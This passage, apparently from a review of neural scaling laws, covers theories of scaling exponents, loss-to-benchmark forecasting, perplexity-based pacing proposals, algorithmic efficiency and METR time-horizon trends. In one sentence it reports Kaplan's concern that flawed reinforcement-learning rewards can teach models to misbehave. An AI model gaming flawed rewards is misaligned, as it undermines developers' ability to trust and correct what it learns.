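The theory is more useful for explaining why scaling curves stay straight for so long. In d dimensions, halving the side of each region takes 2^d times as many parameters. With 90 dimensions, increasing the parameter count by six orders of magnitude shrinks the side by only 14 percent. Almost any smooth function of the side would look like a power law over such a small change. If this account is right, a line that is straight over six orders of magnitude in model size is still a local approximation, because the loss depends on the side and the side has changed so little. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the logarithm of the largest model size still on the line grows in proportion to d, and their experiments with artificial data roughly agree.

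They also describe how the slope could change. The surface might be thin in some directions, like a pancake. A small model doesn't need to divide the thin directions, but once its regions are as small as the surface's thickness, it can improve further only by dividing those directions too. Suppose there are ten wide directions of length 1 and ten thin ones of length 0.1. The exponent is 4/10, or 0.4, up to about 10^10 regions, then falls to 4/20, or 0.2. Runs below that point would show little sign of the change.

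### Four regimes with different exponents

The geometric argument assumes that the resource being increased is the scarce one. Bahri and colleagues also consider the case where that resource is already plentiful, which gives four regimes in total.

| What increases | Compared with the other resource | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scarce | Proportional to 1/d |
| Parameters | Scarce | Proportional to 1/d |
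| Data | Plentiful | 1 |
| Network width | Plentiful | 1 |

They call the regimes in the top two rows resolution-limited, because the network needs more data or parameters to distinguish finer details. The other two are variance-limited. When a fixed model has plentiful data, the error that remains because the dataset is finite comes from the randomness of the sample, and the variance of an average over D examples shrinks as 1/D. A similar argument shows that the error due to finite width shrinks as 1/width for a very wide network trained on a fixed dataset. The number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so the exponent for parameters is 1/2.

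In these regimes, an exponent of 1 describes how quickly the loss approaches a plateau set by the other resource, so it doesn't imply rapid progress. If someone keeps adding data to a fixed model, the total loss flattens while its distance from the plateau starts to fall faster. A slope measured in one regime therefore can't be extended into another, and the ratio of data to parameters helps show which regime applies.

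Bahri and colleagues found all four regimes in experiments with deep networks on standard image datasets. As the theory requires, the exponents of 1 did not depend on the architecture or the data. The smaller exponents were clearly linked to the dimension of the data for artificial data, but much less clearly for real images. Merging image classes into broader ones did not change the smaller exponents, but changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect.

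### Predicting an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes the most specific prediction so far for language. The prediction applies to models limited by data rather than by size or compute, and uses two measurements of the text.

One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they move apart. If the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β, a model needs enough text to distinguish it from chance. Random fluctuations in the counts shrink as D^−1/2, where D is the number of training tokens, so the longest distance at which the model can use a link grows as

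n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The other measurement is how much earlier text helps. Let the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approach its limit as n^−γ. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its range n*, the loss above the floor is proportional to (n*)^−γ, or

D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short generated stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a data exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025. On TinyStories, doubling the usable range would take 3.4 times as much text and remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

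They then trained language models from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions within their uncertainties, for up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 on Wikipedia. The theory also predicts how the loss depends on the number of previous tokens available. When rescaled with the measured β and γ, the curves for different numbers of tokens fell roughly on a single curve. This is stronger evidence than a matching slope, because a wrong theory could get one slope right by chance.

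The prediction still depends partly on neural networks. Counting every possible context is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, although several architectures gave consistent values. Their rescaling also works only if the floor is negligible. Otherwise, a straight-line fit to those losses will underestimate γ, just as leaving out the floor lowers other fitted exponents.

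The tests cover dependencies over a few tens of tokens, while current models can use contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory itself gives reasons for the slope to change between these scales. In the Wikipedia text, the correlation between tokens follows one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first, which covers the range their models could learn. With enough data to learn dependencies longer than 32 tokens, the same formula would give a different exponent. The power law must also end when the range a model can learn reaches its context length.

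### Are the exponents the same everywhere?

If Cagnetta's theory is right, a different collection of text can have a different exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose the opposite. In a position paper from June 2026, they argue that current language models share the same exponents, and that data and architecture mainly change the coefficients, the constants that multiply each power law. Their formula is

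L = L₀ + c_t/t^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_l/l

where L₀ is the floor, m is the network's width, l is its number of layers, and t is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate over all updates.

Each exponent has its own explanation. The one-third comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When the right prediction puts most of the probability on a few tokens, the training signal weakens as the model approaches that prediction, in a way that produces the one-third exponent. The width term arises because networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other, and this interference shrinks as 1/m. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work, and averaging over them makes the error shrink as 1/l.

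The familiar laws follow from these. The number of parameters is about 12m²l, so if width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), and the error from limiting them falls as N^(−1/3). When a model sees each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to data, so the data exponent is also 1/3. With equal exponents for parameters and data, the best model size grows as C^(1/2), and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6).

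A fixed exponent would make forecasts much more precise. In the earlier example, curves with exponents of 0.135 and 0.214 fit the same runs equally well but predicted losses of 1.81 and 1.96 at a million times the starting compute. A theory that fixed the exponent at 1/6 would rule out both curves. If the theory were wrong, the narrower forecast would give false confidence.

The evidence for an exponent of one-third is strongest for training time. When Liu and Gore left that exponent free for four Pythia models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker, because Liu and Gore fitted three constants to only six Pythia models. Hoffmann's runs covered a wider range of shapes, and the formula fitted them well after Liu and Gore excluded runs with too little training. But the exponents were fixed in that fit, and other values might also fit well, because the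 floor and the coefficients can adjust to compensate. The predicted compute exponent of 0.167 lies between the 0.155 from Hoffmann's fit and the 0.178 from Epoch AI's refit, but Porian's carefully tuned runs gave about 0.1.

Different causes can also produce the same exponent. Bahri's theory and Liu and Gore's both describe an error that shrinks as 1/width. Bahri's attributes it to random variation between networks that have more parameters than data, while Liu and Gore's attributes it to interference between stored features.

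Liu and Gore suggest that their theory and Cagnetta's could each be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, its predictions become more concentrated, and the exponent rises to one-third. In that case, a data slope measured on small training sets would underestimate the benefit of adding data. With an exponent of 0.141, a tenfold increase in data reduces the loss above the floor to 72 percent of its earlier value, compared with 46 percent for an exponent of one-third.

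### An exponent that depends on earlier training

Other experiments have found exponents that vary with the training procedure. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained language models in two stages, in more than 450 runs. After training on web text, they either continued with code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and trained it further on web text. With D₁ tokens in the first stage and D₂ in the second, the final loss followed

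L = E + A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·ln D₁)

A model trained on more text in the first stage starts the second stage with a lower loss but improves more slowly from there. The exponent for second-stage tokens is α₂ − α₃·ln D₁, so each tenfold increase in first-stage tokens lowers the exponent by the same amount.

Liew and Kato compared this formula with versions that have a fixed exponent, predicting each data point from all the others. The changing exponent gave more accurate predictions for every procedure they tried. For models doubled in size by copying their layers, the typical error was 0.0028, compared with 0.0078 for the same formula with a fixed exponent. For continued training on code, the difference was smaller, 0.0016 compared with 0.0021. They also found that heavily trained models had larger gradients in the second stage, which may mean that further optimization was harder.

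The new formula can't hold everywhere either. If D₁ is large enough, the exponent becomes negative, and more training would raise the loss. With the fitted constants, that would take about 10^17 first-stage tokens, and Liew and Kato expect the law to fail well before then.

A fixed exponent could produce a similar slowdown if earlier training counted as a head start. Suppose the loss above the floor is proportional to (H + D₂)^−α, where H is the amount of second-stage training equivalent to the first stage. The local exponent for D₂ is then α·D₂/(H + D₂), which decreases as H increases. But this curve steepens on a log-log plot as D₂ grows, while Liew and Kato's results for each starting model lay close to a power law with a floor.

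The two explanations also differ on whether the curves for different starting models eventually cross. With a head start, the curves converge but never cross, whereas if the exponent really changes, they cross and models with less first-stage training eventually do better. Liew and Kato looked for the crossing by training small models on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The differences were too small to distinguish from noise, even after they repeated the final part of training with several seeds, and a larger model showed no crossing either.

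These results show why a claim that an exponent is universal would need to state clearly which training procedures it covers. They don't directly refute Liu and Gore's hypothesis, which is about ordinary one-stage training. But in the preliminary comparison mentioned earlier, the exponent for small transformers seemed to depend on the scheme for setting initial values and learning rates, even in ordinary training.

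### Experiments that could decide

The clearest test would train the same architecture, with equally careful tuning, on several collections of text for which Cagnetta's theory predicts different exponents. The floor is a nuisance in such a comparison, but it cancels if we look at successive improvements. Suppose that the amount of data grows by a factor λ twice, giving losses L₁, L₂ and L₃. If the loss is a constant plus a power law in the data, then

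(L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃) = λ^α

For a fixed model size, the constant can include the floor and the penalty for having too few parameters, provided the penalties add up. With tenfold steps, Cagnetta's exponents predict a ratio of 1.38 for Wikipedia and 1.53 for TinyStories, while an exponent of one-third predicts 2.15 for both.

Noise makes this harder. If the two improvements are 0.3 and 0.2 nats, and the loss varies by 0.02 between seeds, the measured ratio is 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.3. That could provide early evidence for or against one-third, but it couldn't distinguish the two collections of text. Averaging over 20 seeds at each size would reduce the standard error to about 0.07, just enough to start telling them apart.

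The range of data matters as much as the precision. Liu and Gore allow the exponent to depend on the data early in training, so different slopes on small training sets would not refute them. The runs would have to continue until the models' predictions were concentrated on a few tokens. Universality would be favoured if the slopes then approached one-third on every collection, and Cagnetta's account if they still differed as the text statistics predict.

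Another test would separate the amount of text from the amount of training. Liu and Gore argue that training is limited mainly by the number of updates, so reusing a large and varied enough collection of text should keep lowering the loss. In Cagnetta's theory, the number of distinct tokens limits how far back a model can find useful links, and rereading the same text doesn't make weak correlations easier to distinguish from chance. Researchers could train one group of models on new text and another on repeated text, with the same number of updates. If the two groups' losses stayed close well beyond the point where Cagnetta's theory predicts that the repeated text will run out of usable links, the number of updates would be the better variable for extrapolation.

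## Judging claims about abilities, efficiency and future progress

Most public claims about AI concern test scores, the resources needed to reach a given performance, or how soon models will be able to do some job, rather than loss. The same checks apply, but these claims often rest on an extra fitted curve or a different pair of axes, so extrapolations can fail in more ways.

### From compute to loss to test score

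Researchers often forecast a test score in two steps. They extrapolate the loss as a function of compute, then turn the predicted loss L into a score with a second curve fitted to existing models. A common choice for the second curve is logistic:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k·(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model has achieved half that gain, and k sets how steeply the score rises. If s is the share of the gain achieved, a small error in the loss changes the score by a·k·s·(1 − s) times that error. This factor is close to zero at both ends of the curve and largest in the middle.

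Suppose a test has four answer choices per question, so guessing scores 25 percent on average, and suppose L₀ is 2.0 and k is 20 per nat. The table applies this curve to the three loss curves that fit equally well in the earlier example.

| Compute, relative to the starting point | True curve: loss and score | Floor 1.6: loss and score | Floor 1.9: loss and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33, 25% | 2.34, 25% | 2.32, 25% |
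| 1,000 | 2.15, 29% | 2.14, 29% | 2.16, 28% |
| 10,000 | 2.03, 52% | 2.00, 63% | 2.06, 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90, 91% | 1.81, 98% | 1.96, 77% |

At 10,000 times the starting compute, the two fits differ by 0.06 nats in loss and by 21 points in score. At a million times, predicting a loss 0.09 nats too low raises the predicted score by 7 points, while predicting one 0.06 nats too high lowers it by 14, because the score curve flattens towards 100 percent.

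This example assumes we know the second curve exactly. Someone whose largest run used 100 times the starting compute would have seen only scores of about 25 percent and could not have estimated L₀.

Scores on real tests often don't follow any simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of language models. The score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 tests (39 percent). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, fell as the loss improved, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

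They also found that the choice of text used to measure the loss can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. The RedPajama models scored better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored better at a given loss on computer code. The likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so its models predict code well for their general ability. A C4 model with the same loss on code is therefore probably stronger overall.

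Lourie and colleagues then compared results on ten tests that two studies had both used, and found different trends on three of them. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the second. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

BoolQ also shows why the 39 percent figure depends on more than the tests themselves. Some of the irregular tests might look smoother over a wider range, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might make more scores predictable. Averages over many tests are also smoother than scores on individual tests.

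Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network. The network forecasts a model's scores from the model's earlier scores, the compute until the next measurement, and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual words. They trained it on data from 144 runs on 66 tests. For each new run, the network saw the first 20 percent of the scores and predicted the rest.

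Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves. Hu and colleagues had given the logistic curves the true future loss, so their entire error came from the second step. A real forecast would add the error in predicting the loss. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on models from unfamiliar families as on new runs of familiar ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging the loss discards useful information. Their comparison suggests that adding the average loss can even make the network do worse. They trained one version on past scores alone and another on past scores plus the average loss, and the version without the loss did better on 8 of the 10 tests they list separately. Much of the network's advantage over logistic curves may therefore come from its access to the run's early scores, which the logistic curves did not use.

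The network also solves an easier problem than the one most readers care about. Going from 20 to 100 percent of a run is a fivefold increase in training compute, and the prediction requires early scores from that run, which don't exist for a model that nobody has started to train.

### The same loss with different abilities

The loss in these forecasts comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. This became a practical problem in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so ranking models by either gives the same order.

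In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The argument for using perplexity is that it has stayed informative while one benchmark after another became too easy. On OpenAI's internal code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But Pachocki also wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers may therefore be able to predict a model's loss without being able to predict its abilities.

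Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures Kaplan used in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The ability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

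| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to misbehave.

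Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, and had proposed combining it with other measurements. The two therefore disagree more about how much to rely on loss than about the facts. Kaplan's figures show that a curve that predicts ability from loss, fitted to models trained without much reinforcement learning, fails for models trained with a lot of it. They don't show that scaling laws for loss itself are wrong.

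Losses are also hard to compare between models because they are averaged per token. If a new way of splitting text uses 10 percent fewer tokens for the same document, a model that predicts the document equally well will have an 11 percent higher loss per token, for example 1.01 instead of 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's plot may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is better to compare losses per character or byte of the same text.

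### Efficiency gains that change with scale

Another common claim is that a new algorithm is, say, three times as efficient as an old one, meaning that it reaches the same loss with a third of the compute. A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose both algorithms have the same floor, and the loss above it is A₁·C^−γ₁ with the old algorithm and A₂·C^−γ₂ with the new one. To match the new algorithm at compute C, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

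(A₁/A₂)^(1/γ₁) · C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. Otherwise the gain is itself a power law in compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In the example, the design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. By the formula above, an exponent 11 percent larger, for example 0.167 instead of 0.150, would be enough to produce that change. Such a difference would be easy to miss in small runs.

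Gains can also shrink with scale, as the gain from a shorter warmup does.

An estimate of how fast algorithms are improving therefore depends on what they are compared with. In Davidson's invented example, if compute grew a thousandfold and nobody discovered anything, the new design's advantage over the old one would still more than double. Algorithms would seem to be improving if the old design were the baseline, but not if the new one were.

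*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes 91 percent of the total efficiency gain to innovations whose benefits grow with compute. That figure comes from extending curves to the 2025 compute frontier, so it needs the same scrutiny as other extrapolations. Over six orders of magnitude of compute, an error of 0.05 in the ratio of the two exponents changes the estimated gain by a factor of two.

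A comment on *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that a mixture of experts and an ordinary model need quite different ratios of tokens to parameters. An experiment that doesn't find the best ratio for each will understate the gain from using a mixture of experts.

These measurements matter for the debate about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster without much additional hardware. Many models of this process depend on a ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. But past growth in compute may have inflated the measured gains, and r could be lower if compute stayed fixed.

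Davidson accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months rather than across a thousandfold increase in compute. In another invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency has improved by a factor of 3.3. If the company instead trains a model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 operations, the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, an improvement by a factor of 2.5.

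That difference matters more when r is close to 1. The growth in efficiency falls by 24 percent on a logarithmic scale, which would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.91. If r were 3, the correction wouldn't matter. Davidson is also guessing about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the second kind of comparison.

Another reason for doubt comes from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, in which a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, fixed compute would make discoveries rarer as well as less valuable, and correcting the size of each gain would not account for there being fewer discoveries.

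### Whether scaling is ending

Some people who say that scaling is ending mean that developers are running out of data or money. Others mean that a lower loss won't lead to the abilities they care about. A bend in the loss curve doesn't support either view by itself, though people often cite it for both.

When a power law has a floor, its local exponent falls as the loss approaches the floor. In the earlier example of compute-optimal training, four successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.12 nats. Each improvement is about two-thirds of the one before, and this continues indefinitely. A sudden drop in that ratio, such as an improvement of 0.10 nats after one of 0.27, would be better evidence of a new limit than shrinking improvements alone, provided the runs used the same recipe and were tuned equally carefully.

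Test scores can also improve by larger amounts as the improvements in loss get smaller. On the hypothetical four-answer test, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 nats and leaves the score at 25 percent. The fourth tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.12 nats but raises the score from 29 to 52 percent.

The floor is uncertain, which matters for forecasts such as Pachocki's expectation of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Suppose the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−1/6), and a developer wants to go from 0.76 to 0.69. This takes about 7 times the compute if the floor is 0.50, and about 430 times if it is 0.65. Both floors are hypothetical, and OpenAI says the true one is unknown. Better algorithms or data could reduce either figure.

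The strongest argument that scaling will slow concerns the supply of data and the price of compute. Stanford University's AI100 study, which convenes a panel of experts every five years, published its third report in November 2026. As Constantin (2026) describes it in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits compute and data with the main advances of the past five years, but says that new high-quality data are running short and that compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

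In the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of data limits how much a larger model can help. With Hoffmann's constants, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a loss penalty of 0.034 nats for its size and 0.084 for its data. If the amount of text can't grow, adding parameters can lower the loss by at most 0.034 nats. These figures extend the formula far beyond its fitted range, but any formula with separate penalties for size and data implies a limit of this kind. Someone who extrapolated a straight line from runs with plentiful data would miss it.

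The argument on the other side rests on the record so far. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in July 2026, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The prominent sceptics it describes include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks larger language models alone won't reach human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field has returned to an age of research, now with big computers. LeCun's view could be true even if loss follows a power law indefinitely, so more loss measurements can't settle whether he is right.

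An earlier dispute shows how easily people can misread a plateau. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Bloomberg and The Information reported in late 2024 that recent large training runs had disappointed the leading companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed, saying that one of the supposedly disappointing models had scaled as expected and that Anthropic was using it to train smaller ones.

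OpenAI's later figures support parts of both accounts. The pretraining loss of its models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. Abilities kept improving during that flat period, mostly because of reinforcement learning and reasoning, so the flat loss did not mean that AI progress had stopped. Extrapolating from it would also have missed the 2026 fall.

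A plot of loss against date isn't a scaling curve either, because compute may not grow steadily. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which is at most 2.6 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model from 2024. With an exponent of 0.178, that much extra compute removes only about 16 percent of the loss above the floor. If the loss of such models had stayed nearly flat, that would have been weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute.

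METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, which changed several times during the study. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

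This doesn't contradict the AI100 panel's forecast of a shift towards better algorithms. METR was sure that faster growth in compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and thought the use of AI in research explained most of it. Progress could therefore continue, or speed up, while scaling in the narrow sense contributes less.

### Doubling times

Forecasts of AI progress often have time on the horizontal axis and a constant doubling time. If a quantity H doubles every T months, then

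H = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

The logarithm of an exponential trend is linear in time t, not in ln t. The trend is therefore straight on a semi-log plot, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and bends upwards on a log-log plot. But over a short enough period, almost any growing curve looks straight on a semi-log plot, for the same reason that short stretches of other curves resemble power laws.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

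Computing the slope separately for each segment shows the change. The table uses horizons that Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* for models released up to February 2026.

| Models | Months between releases | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 21 | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
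| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 to 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last row is weak evidence on its own. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. Even if GPT-5's horizon were exactly 3 hours, the doubling time could be from 1.3 to 8 months. Lee reasonably concluded in April 2026 that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR has since added much longer tasks, and the faster trend has held up.

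The older trend underestimated progress by about a factor of four in less than two years. A horizon of about an hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

Whether the new slope lasts depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses an earlier update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or the same 3.6-month doubling time. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since raising that share from 1 to 50 percent gives a one-time fiftyfold boost. By November 2026 the slowdown had not come. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the doubling time could get even shorter.

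The choice of models also affects the slope. METR found that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That interpretation is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included.

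The choice of tasks may matter most. METR's trend comes largely from tasks whose answers a program can check, which also suit reinforcement learning. Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

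In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict the METR trend. For example, the horizon for tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the trend implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, these rates roughly imply that the task length at which the agents succeed half the time rose from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. Under the same assumption, the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time was only 13 minutes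 in March and 16 in October.

These estimates are crude because they rest on two points for each month, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside the measured task lengths. But they show how Naam and METR could both be right, since agents can quickly become able to do longer tasks some of the time while their reliability on short ones improves slowly. A doubling time measured at 50 percent success shouldn't be applied to work that needs 80 or 99 percent.

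Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims that progress is exponential, or has hit a wall, need a scale of ability on which each additional unit means the same improvement, and that AI has no such scale. Time horizons are measured in hours, but the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks need not be as hard as the step from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks. A forecast that a model will complete a specified kind of task by a specified date avoids this problem, because it can be checked without deciding how much better the model has become.

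Such forecasts are still very sensitive to the slope. If a horizon of 27 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches about 290 hours after two years, or seven weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.
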